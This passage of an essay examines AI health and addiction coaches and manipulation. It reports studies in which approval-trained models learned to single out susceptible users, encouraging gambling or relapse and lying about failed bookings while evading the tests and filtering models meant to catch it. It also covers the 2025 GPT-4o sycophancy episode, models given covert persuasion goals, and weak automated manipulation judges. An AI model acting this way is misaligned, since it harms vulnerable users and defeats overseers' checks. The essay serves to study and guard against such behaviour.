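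To check whether the model was just reacting to the word "gullible", Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out from the rest of the conversation which users were susceptible. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A trait can therefore guide the targeting even if it doesn't look like a weakness, and an AI coach with months of stored conversations would have far more to go on than a favourite colour.

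### Why the tests and remedies failed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. These check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question to match the user's, or praises a poem more when the user likes it. The scores often barely changed, and for the model trained with 2% susceptible users they didn't change at all. None of the tests included a gullible user who wanted permission to gamble, so the learned behaviour never appeared.

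Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data was one remedy, but it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a company using it could have become more confident in a model that was still encouraging people to relapse.

Another attempted fix was to have a second model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in several settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and started talking users out of their trips, which the second model often missed. In the therapy setting, the second model caught most of the blatant cases, but some borderline ones got through, and Llama still learned from them to encourage bad habits.

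These results show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed some of them to reward harmful replies. They admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as the good experiences that followed risky choices. They also chose the 2% figure themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. Companies train their models on much more than approval. The Llama 3 model had eight billion parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards, though the same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion. A more capable model might also be better at telling users apart, so the small size of these models isn't clearly a reason to worry less.

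### What happened with real users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

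The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It has since said the launch was the wrong decision.

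As in the experiment, approval made the model behave worse and the usual tests missed it. But OpenAI's model was sycophantic enough in general use that people noticed within days. If a model encouraged only the 2% of users who liked being encouraged, the other 98% would see nothing wrong, and the 2% might not complain.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When users described harmful actions, the models endorsed them 47% of the time, according to Stanford (2026). That figure needs some care because, in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted only replies that explicitly took a side, and a typical model took a side on less than a quarter of the harmful statements.

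The preprint also describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they thought its replies were better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Training on their ratings would have rewarded the model for misleading them. Warning people may not help much, since The Decoder reports that telling participants the reply came from an AI made no difference.

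The effects may also build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 people. Sycophantic replies consistently made people feel good at the time, but didn't make them feel more connected to the people in their lives. This could matter a great deal to someone already hiding an eating disorder or gambling debts from their family. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes users' online discussions. Many people found flattery merely irritating, but about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction-like dependence on it.

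None of these studies tested coaching on food or addiction, and a quarrel is very different from a craving. The studies do support one assumption behind the simulations, that real people reward replies that mislead them, but they don't show that any commercial model has learned to single out the people who are easiest to mislead.

### Does manipulation need an intention?

Suppose the company behind Theo's recovery coach trains it on users' approval. After a few months, it starts telling some people, late at night, that one small bet won't hurt. Theo is one of them, and he clicks thumbs up. Nobody at the company wrote this reply, wanted it or knows about it. A defender of the company could argue as follows:

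1. Manipulation requires an intention.
2. A language model has no intentions.
3. So a language model can't manipulate anyone.

Sax agrees with the first premise, and says it would be incoherent to claim that someone was manipulated by accident. Sax has a point, since a wet evening may make Theo gloomy and more likely to bet, but the weather doesn't manipulate him. However, rain doesn't fall because gloomy people bet, whereas the coach tells Theo that one bet won't hurt, and does so because people like him responded well to such replies. This comparison suggests that manipulation has to be aimed at the person in some way, and an intention might be only one way of aiming it.

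The second premise depends on what an intention is. If an intention requires conscious wanting, there is little reason to think the coach has one. If a plan that guides behaviour is enough, the evidence is mixed. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning quite often included a willingness to deceive the user, almost always supposedly for the user's own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply. And if this reasoning were sincere, the intention would probably clear the model of manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, because the model would be trying to move users towards what it took to be best for them.

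Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about the model. The designers may still be manipulating Theo. This is plausible if the company constantly runs experiments to find out what keeps people using its app. A burglar who tries every door in a street intends to enter whichever house is unlocked, even with no particular house in mind. Similarly, a company can intend to exploit whatever weaknesses its experiments reveal.

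Theo's company is different, because it wanted a helpful coach and took approval as a sign of helpfulness. Sax says that companies which optimise indiscriminately for engagement "knowingly introduce and accept the risk" of manipulating people. But that is recklessness, which by his own first condition isn't yet manipulation. The case changes if the company finds out what the coach is telling people like Theo and leaves it running because they keep subscribing, since the company is then using the reply on purpose.

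Another response, which Klenk gives, is that the fault lies in carelessness. The company wanted Theo's approval and didn't ask whether the coach was earning it by helping him understand anything. This fits many companies that train on approval, but it applies less well to a careful one. Suppose Theo's company had run every standard test and found nothing, as Williams and colleagues did. It would be hard to call the company careless, yet the coach would still have exploited Theo's craving. Calling the model careless doesn't help either, because software that cares about nothing is indifferent to reasons in everything it writes, including its most accurate replies.

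The remaining possibility is to look at why training favoured the behaviour. Some orchids look so much like female bees that males try to mate with them, which spreads the orchids' pollen. The orchid intends nothing, but the resemblance exists because it fools bees. On this view, the coach manipulates Theo in a similar way, because training kept replies like this one when they won approval, and they won approval by appealing to users' cravings. A truthful reminder wouldn't count as manipulation if training had kept it because it informed people. Tessa's dieting advice wouldn't count either, since there is no sign that anything had favoured it for its effect on users.

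This account fits Theo's case best, but applying it requires knowing how the AI came to behave as it does, which outsiders often don't. A companion may be clingy because its makers trained it to prolong conversations, or because it is imitating clingy characters in fiction. Under this account, only the first is manipulation, even if the words are identical.

It also doesn't settle who is to blame. The company behind the coach chose what to reward, keeps the training records and can change both. It can therefore be blamed even if, as a critic could say, software "manipulates" only in the same figurative sense as an orchid, which nobody blames. How much the company is to blame depends on what it knew and what it should have checked. A company that trains a gambling coach on thumbs-up ratings today can't plausibly call the problem unforeseeable, because Williams and colleagues described it in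 2024 and OpenAI had to withdraw a model the following year.

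## Coaching designs that support the user's own decisions

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not whether it helped them decide anything. Designers who want a better goal than approval have mostly borrowed from a theory of motivation and a style of counselling, both decades older than language models.

### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, holds that people change more willingly and for longer when they feel that they are acting by choice (autonomy), that they can do what they set out to do (competence), and that they are close to other people and matter to them (relatedness).

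The theory also ranks motives by how fully people have made them their own. A man might stop smoking because his insurer pays him to, because he would feel ashamed if he didn't, or because he wants to be able to run around with his grandchildren. The theory predicts that the third motive will last longest.

In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts uses the theory to criticise apps that rely on badges, streaks and guilt. These motivate people from outside, so the new habit may end when the person deletes the app. In an earlier review of 15 studies that applied the theory to behaviour change technology, Alberts and two colleagues found that 11 tried to make people enjoy the app instead of helping them see the value of the habit. But a gambler, for example, can enjoy a nightly check-in with an app and still want to bet just as much.

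The theory measures whether people feel autonomous, not whether they are autonomous in the philosophers' sense. Kamphorst and Kalis point out that people may not notice that something has limited their autonomy, or may feel limited when nothing has.

### Drawing out reasons instead of supplying them

Motivational interviewing suits people who are unsure about changing. They tend to defend whichever side the other person attacks, so the counsellor draws out their own reasons instead of arguing. The counsellor asks open questions, affirms the person's strengths, reflects back what they have said and summarises. The two of them first build trust, then choose a subject, then discuss the person's reasons, and only then make a plan.

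Suppose that before setting his drinking limit, Sam tells a coach he should probably cut down, but the pub on Friday is the only place he sees his friends. A coach trying to persuade him replies, "Alcohol is bad for your sleep and your liver. You could meet your friends for coffee instead." Sam says coffee wouldn't be the same and that he drinks no more than anyone else at the table. The coach explains why that is a poor comparison, and Sam says he'll think about it.

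A coach that draws out Sam's own reasons for change begins, "Fridays matter to you because of your friends, and you've also been wondering about drinking less. What got you wondering?" Sam says he is useless on Saturday mornings and keeps missing the start of his son's football match. "You'd like to be there for kick-off," says the coach. "What would have to change on Friday?" Sam thinks he could switch to soft drinks halfway through the evening.

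The persuading coach gave Sam true and relevant reasons, and he rejected them. The coach didn't manipulate him, but it made a practical mistake by getting him to argue for drinking. General chatbots seem prone to the same mistake. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models gave generic or directive replies to people who were unsure, and pushed them towards action too early.

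### Proposals for AI coaches

*Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) aims for "volitional" behaviour change, meaning change that people make willingly. Erkan Basar's doctoral research suggests one way to pursue it. He designed conversations that follow counsellors' strategies, including motivational interviewing, instead of having a language model generate them freely. The model makes the wording more varied and flexible (Radboud University, *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*). Basar advises against using general-purpose chatbots to change health habits, because their makers design them to keep people engaged. His dissertation found that language models improve the conversations but still need human oversight, according to Radboud University's summary, *Responsible and Healthy Conversations with Engaging Chatbots* (2025).

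Basar also wants chatbots to be engaging, since counselling can't work if people stop turning up, but Alberts argues that falling use may be a sign of success. Both can be right at different times. A smoker in his first week of quitting may need to talk at midnight, but if he still needs to a year later, the coach probably hasn't taught him much.

Kamphorst worried that users would stop comparing a coach's suggestions with their own goals and values. *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems* therefore ends with "anti-complacency" design recommendations. If that worry is right, a coach should regularly prompt users to make the comparison. It could ask Martin for his own idea before offering one, or ask him every month which suggestions he wants to stop getting. Answering these questions takes effort, and some people use a coach to avoid that effort.

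A coach's choice of suggestions also matters. Kamphorst and Kalis sort suggestions by whether users would have thought of the idea themselves and whether they would endorse it. A new and welcome idea gives people more options, while a familiar one may be redundant or a useful reminder. Even a helpful message can backfire. If a user was already heading for the stairs, a text telling her to avoid the lift may remind her that she could take it.

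Another proposal is for the coach to check its assumptions about the user. Some systems keep an explicit model of a person's values and which activities serve them. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that correct such a model when the advice doesn't fit, in *Why don't you do what you said you would?* If Martin ignores a suggestion to skip the weekly meal with his brother, the coach could ask why and correct its model of his values.

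Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to different styles of questioning about a time when they hadn't followed a health goal. Such questions can sound like accusations, as the paper's title does. Multiple-choice questions seemed to limit how fully people could explain themselves. Open questions let them say more but took more time and effort, which may have made the conversation less pleasant. Chen and colleagues call for more research on how the style of questioning affects guilt and similar emotions. Until that is done, a coach should probably ask once and accept "I didn't feel like it" as an answer.

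### Readings from the body

Many AI coaches now use data from watches and other sensors. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn of an "illusion of objectivity". A raised heart rate could come from coffee, exercise or a good film, but "you are stressed" sounds like a measurement. An alert may cause the anxiety it reports, which raises the person's heart rate further and seems to confirm the alert.

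They describe five choices that designers make when they turn readings into words.

| Choice | One end of the range | The other end | What the designer has to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data to show | A general hint, such as a suggestion to rest | The raw readings | Openness against anxiety |
| When to speak | Only when the user asks | Continuous alerts | Early help against dependence |
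| How to frame a reading | A question | An instruction | The user's autonomy against the effort of thinking |
| How confident to sound | Humble | Authoritative | Safety against too much trust |
| Whether users can correct it | No | Yes | Helplessness against control |

Under a proposal called adaptive disclosure, a coach that detects possible anxiety shows less detail, sounds less certain and asks instead of telling. Before settling on an explanation, it might say that the user's body seems more aroused than usual and that exercise, a meeting, excitement or anxiety could be the cause.

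No trial has tested this proposal. One problem is that the coach would have to judge whether someone is anxious from the same uncertain signals that made caution necessary. It may also withhold detail from the people who most want it, without telling them. The coach could avoid that by saying that it has simplified the display and letting them ask for the full reading. Some readings shouldn't be softened at all, since a very slow heartbeat can be a medical danger in anorexia. Lee and Calvo want users to be able to pass high-risk alerts on to professionals.

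### What the experiments found

Bak and colleagues built a chatbot called CounselLLM for people who know their diet is poor but are ambivalent about changing it. They told the underlying model to act as a counsellor and gave it dietary guidelines and examples drawn from short counselling sessions with 52 clients, but didn't retrain it. To counter sycophancy, they also told it to get people to think about the harm their habits might do.

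CounselLLM used more affirmations than human counsellors did. The researchers then tested it against a baseline system with people who were ambivalent about their diet. After talking to CounselLLM, participants were significantly more likely to say they intended to change their diet immediately, though their knowledge and perceptions of healthy eating didn't change. The conversation may have helped them connect what they already knew with what they cared about, which is the purpose of the method, or its friendliness may have put them in the mood to promise something. We can't tell which from stated intentions, because people often fail to act on them.

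*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Mair, 2026) tests Aimi, a chatbot for motivational interviewing. Before Aimi answers, separate steps check the stage of the conversation and whether the user has gone off topic, and then plan the reply. Eighteen adults each had sessions of about 20 minutes with Aimi, with a scripted chatbot, and with a human who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. An expert in motivational interviewing scored the transcripts, and the table gives the median scores.

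| Measure | Aimi | Novice human | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections for each question asked | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of reflections that added meaning instead of repeating | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of users' talk about the habit that favoured change | 91% | 73% | 67% |

Users' ratings of the three didn't differ significantly, and some found that Aimi was long-winded and reflected too often. The results show that a language model can follow the method about as well as a beginner, though only one person did the scoring. They don't show whether anyone exercised more. The participants were playing inactive people, and 12 of the 18 already did the recommended amount of exercise.

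In the largest of the three experiments, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2026) randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots and asked them to set a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon or learning to program. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions. The second guided people step by step from a script. The third added suggestions from a language model to this guidance, the fourth instead added feedback on what the person had written, and the fifth combined the guidance, suggestions and feedback.

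Guidance and feedback led to better goals and better "if-then" plans, which tie an action to a particular moment ("If I get home before seven, I'll cook"). Suggestions made no difference to the main measures of goal quality. This should reassure anyone who shares Kamphorst's worry, because a coach can let people write their own goal first and then help them improve it, apparently with little loss of quality. However, none of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act on their plans. A clear goal can also be harmful. The same feedback would help Leila, who has anorexia, turn a vague wish to eat less into a precise plan.

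### Is this just a subtler kind of steering?

Motivational interviewing is less neutral than it looks. Mair explains that the interviewer reinforces what people say in favour of changing and gently leads them away from what they say against it. If Sam mentions that beer calms his nerves, the coach will acknowledge this and return to the football match. Sam might think he is talking to an impartial listener, whereas it was obvious that the persuading coach was arguing with him.

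On the hidden-influence account, this looks like manipulation if Sam couldn't easily notice the pattern and the coach is exploiting a weakness in how he decides. The coach may be doing so, because people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. The method looks less manipulative on Klenk's definition, because it does show people reasons they have, though only some of them. On Noggle's 1996 account, the method isn't manipulative as long as the designer believes that Sam has most reason to drink less.

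The best defence of the conversation above is that Sam's reasons are true and his own, and that he came for help with drinking. It is a good defence, but it depends on the coach reflecting what he actually said. One of Bak and colleagues' sample clients wants better breakfasts but can't find the time or the recipes. The model counsellor replies that the client sounds "really motivated". This is a small exaggeration, but a client who hears enough of them may come to believe they have made a decision when they haven't.

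A company could make this worse by training a coach to maximise the share of users' talk that favours change. Aimi's 91% counts as skill in the study, but a coach could also reach 91% by making disagreement tiresome. Training on this measure would repeat the mistake of training on thumbs-up ratings.

A coach can avoid most of the problem by being open about its bias. It can say, "I'll mostly ask about your reasons for cutting down. Tell me if you'd rather look at both sides." Counsellors already explore both sides evenly when they shouldn't favour either, for example when someone is deciding whether to donate a kidney. A coach should do the same for someone who hasn't decided whether to change, even if fewer people then choose to change.

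### Screening, numbers and streaks

Designers have to decide whether the product should ask new users about eating disorders before letting them set a weight goal. Asking gives users who answer honestly a chance to disclose a problem before the coach has praised them for eating less, and clinicians already have short questionnaires for this purpose.

However, screening makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 new users have an eating disorder, and that a questionnaire catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,600 people, miss 400 and wrongly flag 9,800, so about six in seven of those flagged wouldn't have an eating disorder. The company would also hold a sensitive list that would be valuable to advertisers. Screening is therefore worth doing if the consequence of being flagged is mild, such as starting with goals for sleep or regular meals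 and being advised to talk with a doctor before setting any weight goal. A flag isn't a good reason to lock someone out, and the company should keep looking for warning signs in users who weren't flagged.

Hiding weights and calorie counts gives a rigid thinker fewer numbers to turn into rules. But someone with diabetes may need numbers to stay safe, and people who can't see their weight in the app may step on the scales more often. Some eating disorder clinics weigh patients without showing them the result, while others show it so that patients can learn to cope with it. For a general coach, the sensible default is to leave numbers out unless the user has a reason to want them, and to tell users that it is doing so. Someone who has disclosed anorexia shouldn't be able to bring back a calorie target with one tap, though this restriction takes a choice away from them.

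Instead of showing a streak, a coach could tell a former gambler that he has gone 39 of the last 40 days without a bet, so that one lapse doesn't erase his record. But members of Alcoholics Anonymous have good reason to celebrate unbroken sobriety, so the coach could let him choose between the two counts. With food, it is safer not to count days below a target at all, because nobody should feel they have to protect a record of eating little.

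### Reasons, exits and other people

Alberts thinks users should understand why a coach makes its suggestions. The simplest way to ensure this is to attach a reason to every prompt, such as "You asked me to check in after losses." Theo can then compare the message with what he wanted. The rule also discourages the company from sending prompts for reasons it would be embarrassed to state, such as "You usually open messages when you're lonely." But a language model can produce a respectable reason for anything, so the reason has to come from the rule or record that actually triggered the message. People may also stop reading reasons that appear under every message. In that case, a short label they can tap for more would be enough.

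Users should be able to leave in one step, and the coach should say a plain goodbye without making them feel guilty, as some companion chatbots do. Some people will leave on a bad night, just when they need help, so the coach can tell them once how to come back and where else to find support. Some choices should still be hard to undo. A gambler who has blocked betting sites for six months wanted the block to be hard to remove, and he can keep it after deleting the coach.

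A good coach would also prepare people to leave. Alberts suggests subscriptions with a "graduation" phase, in which support decreases as people learn to manage by themselves. Few companies will be keen to teach customers to stop paying, but those that charge a fixed price for a course would lose less revenue by doing so than those that rely on monthly fees or advertising.

Referral brings in people who can examine a patient, notice what she leaves out and take responsibility for her care. A chatbot can do none of this reliably, and Basar regards human counsellors as essential even though they can't answer at midnight. But treatment may be expensive or have a long waiting list, and someone who has just managed to tell a chatbot about her bingeing may hear "please see a professional" as a request to stop talking. The coach can help by offering to draft the first message to a doctor and by continuing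 to talk to her while she waits. In most cases it should let her decide whether to contact anyone, because she would soon stop confiding in it if it alerted her family every time her messages seemed worrying.

### Refusing without sending someone away

Some requests call for a refusal, but a bare refusal lacks empathy, which the clinicians who spoke to Pucci and colleagues wanted as well as safety.

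Hannah, who is recovering from anorexia, might ask late one evening for a meal plan with fewer foods. A bare refusal would be, "I can't help with that. Please contact a healthcare provider." A supportive reply could refuse just as firmly: "I won't write a stricter plan, because cutting out foods could bring the anorexia back. It sounds as if tonight was hard. Do you want to tell me about it, or work out what to say to your dietitian?"

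The second reply gives Hannah a reason she can dispute and something to do next. But a long conversation gives the model more chances to say something harmful, and Lee and Calvo warn that empathetic wording can make people trust a system too much and depend on it. To avoid Replika's mistake, the coach has to sympathise with how Hannah feels without agreeing with her about food. That is difficult even for her friends, and a company that can't get its model to do it consistently would do better with a short reply written by a clinician.

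### When the illness sets the goal

All of these designs work poorly for Leila. If a coach asks for her own reasons to lose weight, she can give plenty. If it asks what she values, she may say self-discipline, which it will store and use to tailor its advice. In a program set up for weight loss, motivational interviewing would have the opposite of its intended effect, because the coach would count her wish to eat less as talk in favour of change and gently lead her away from her doubts. She might also report a strong sense of autonomy throughout, because restricting feels like her choice.

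A defender can answer that supporting autonomy means helping people examine and revise their goals, which is different from adopting them. The coach could ask Leila how eating so little affects her degree, and take an interest when she says she is tired of being cold and hungry. Many patients with anorexia are divided about recovery, so a coach can often draw out reasons to recover. But a coach that draws out only those reasons has taken a side. It should tell Leila, "I'm not neutral about this. I want you to get better," so that she can object.

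This answer works as long as Leila can still act on her own reasons. When fear of food overwhelms them, more good questions won't help. Clinics then rely on structure, such as planned meals and a nurse who sits with the patient while she eats. Self-determination theory allows for structure, and Alberts lists balancing structure and freedom as an unsolved design problem. But an app can't supervise a patient's meals in person or check her heart.

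So the objection is correct for some users. The coach can offer to help Leila reach people who can treat her. If she doesn't want treatment, it can ask again another day, but it has no honest way to make her accept.

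## How to test a coach for manipulation

A company that means to respect its users' decisions can still build a coach that manipulates some users. To check for this, the company needs one test for process harm (harm to users' reasoning) and another for outcome harm (harm to their lives).

Manipulation and harm can each happen without the other. If Martin gets the message with the false deadline and orders his pizza anyway, the coach has tried to subvert his reasoning, but he is no worse off. If Leila reads an accurate, neutral answer about nutrition and then skips dinner, she has come to harm without being manipulated. Reviewers who only read the coach's messages would miss the harm to Leila, and researchers who only measured weight would miss the false deadline. If the deadline got Martin to cook, they might even count it as a success.

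### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the subjects were public policy, investment and health. The health task is the closest to coaching. Participants believed they were trying out an AI health platform, and went through five steps:

1. They chose sleep, digestion or inflammation, and read about two invented supplements. One worked better but carried a higher risk of side effects.
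2. They marked on a scale from 0 to 100 which supplement they preferred.
3. They discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges. A comparison group read cards with other people's reviews instead. In both cases the material favoured one supplement.
4. They marked their preference again.
5. They decided whether to give up some of their bonus payment for a short trial of the supplement, and whether to consult a health adviser.

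The researchers always gave the model a secret goal of promoting one of the supplements. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues in the model's replies. The coaching examples in this table are invented.

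| Cue | What it might look like in coaching |
|---|---|
| False promises | "After a month with me you'll never want a cigarette again" |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Renew tonight or your progress is gone" |
| Appeals to guilt | "Your children deserve better than a parent who has a beer" |
| Appeals to fear | Telling someone that one missed walk has damaged their heart |
| Doubt in one's environment | "Doctors don't understand gambling. I do" |
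| Doubt in one's own perception | "You're remembering it wrong. You agreed to this" |
| Othering and maligning | "People who leave this programme are just lazy" |
| Pressure to conform | "Everybody else in your group has logged their meals" |

The researchers counted the cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked that their method worked. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The 8.8% figure is more worrying for coaching, because few companies would tell a coach to manipulate people, but many might give it a commercial goal that users don't know about.

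Using more than three times as many manipulative cues didn't make the model significantly better at changing people's minds about policy. So a company can't infer how much its coach influences people from how often the coach uses manipulative tactics, or the reverse.

The next table shows how the model's effects varied by subject. The figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a result after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

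| Subject | Switched sides: told to manipulate | Switched sides: covert goal only | Committed money: told to manipulate | Committed money: covert goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The effects were weakest in health. Among people who first preferred the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 46% of those who read the cards. The model given only a covert goal did no better than the cards. About one person in ten in every group paid for a trial of a supplement, and the small differences between groups could easily be chance.

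These results don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health task, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Choosing between two unfamiliar supplements is also very different from deciding whether to eat dinner during a relapse.

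Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other people and casting doubt on outside sources correlated with more. But the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so fear may not have caused the resistance. Even if fear does put most people off, it might work on someone with anorexia, who is already far too afraid of gaining weight. The experiments didn't test this, because Akbulut and colleagues left the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work.

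Their measure of outcomes also has limits. It recorded whether people moved towards the model's goal, but not whether their reasons were good or bad. The researchers also deliberately used an invented supplement, which could do little harm, because they thought it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

### Can a machine recognise manipulation?

Nobody can read every reply in thousands of conversations, so Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to count the cues. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear-cut examples that experts had labelled. Its accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3% on a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

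Experts also reviewed some of the hard cases. Their agreement with the automated judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15, and their agreement with lay raters was −0.046. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than ordinary people are. That is true, but 0.15 is still very low, and the sample was small.

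Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since philosophers also disagree about borderline cases, such as the message that compared Martin with other users. An automated judge can find false deadlines in a million messages, but its verdicts on borderline messages shouldn't be final. A company that reports a rate of manipulation should also report how often its judge and its experts agreed.

### What two persuasion trials suggest about coaching

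Two 2026 studies of persuasion seem to reach opposite conclusions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

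AI was also better than canvassers at raising money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can produce. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to a human's speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. But the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

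In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert influence in everyday use. They built a general chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

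Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points. During the covert persuasion, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade.

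A coach doesn't have this difficulty, because people open it to talk about food, drinking or betting. A better comparison is a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media favourably to half of them and gave the other half a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. So the 1-point result is a poor guide to what a slanted coach could do.

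The trials don't show that a coach could easily change someone's habits, either. People can change their minds about a policy without changing what they do, and many heavy drinkers already believe they should drink less but still drink heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers who had chosen to take part, while a coach's users may have relied on it for months. Neither study set out to recruit people with an addiction or an eating disorder.

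Both also report averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average change would be 0.02 standard deviations, less than the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found and reasonably called small.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to persuade people with information, which isn't manipulation if the information is accurate and relevant. But their finding about false claims means a company can't rely on users to notice when a coach misleads them, so somebody has to check the coach's facts.

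### Fixed prompts and simulated users

The easiest way to test a model is to send it a fixed list of prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to look for six "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, such as favouring the developer's own products and posing as the user's friend to keep them talking. Other language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them on average. The rate ranged from 30% for the best of the 14 models tested to 61% for the worst.

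The models tested are now old, and the prompts were meant to provoke bad replies, so the 48% figure doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary use. But the fixed list of prompts lets anyone repeat the test on a new model and compare the results.

For coaching, DarkBench has more serious gaps. It scores one reply to each prompt, so it can't detect a coach that wears people down over a month. It tests models without the instructions a coaching company would add. It also omits nagging and "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad about declining an offer). Kran and colleagues expect both in apps with notifications and in services that sell subscriptions. They suggest developers could train their models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns, but a company that did this would need new prompts for its next test.

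*CogManip* (2026) similarly criticizes single-reply tests in general, and describes newer tests in which a model tries to persuade a simulated person over several turns. Simulated users can lie, relapse or threaten to cancel without anyone getting hurt. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites simulations based on documented cases of harm. Over more than 157,000 turns of conversation, they found systematic safety failures associated with depression, addiction and suicide.

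Simulations are less reliable for measuring how often manipulation happens. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. They think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. Simulated patients may also be too candid. If one announces her anorexia in the first message, the test doesn't show how the coach treats someone who hides it.

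### Clinicians and monitoring after release

Clinicians like those Winecoff and Klyman interviewed can recognise harm in a reply that seems harmless to an engineer. Clinicians are expensive, but an audit needs at least two for each reply, rather than the one Pucci and colleagues had, because clinicians disagree with each other.

Reviewers should also see the whole conversation. "Well done, that's another good day" is a kind reply to a user who has just eaten lunch with a friend, but it is dangerous if she has been lowering her target for three weeks.

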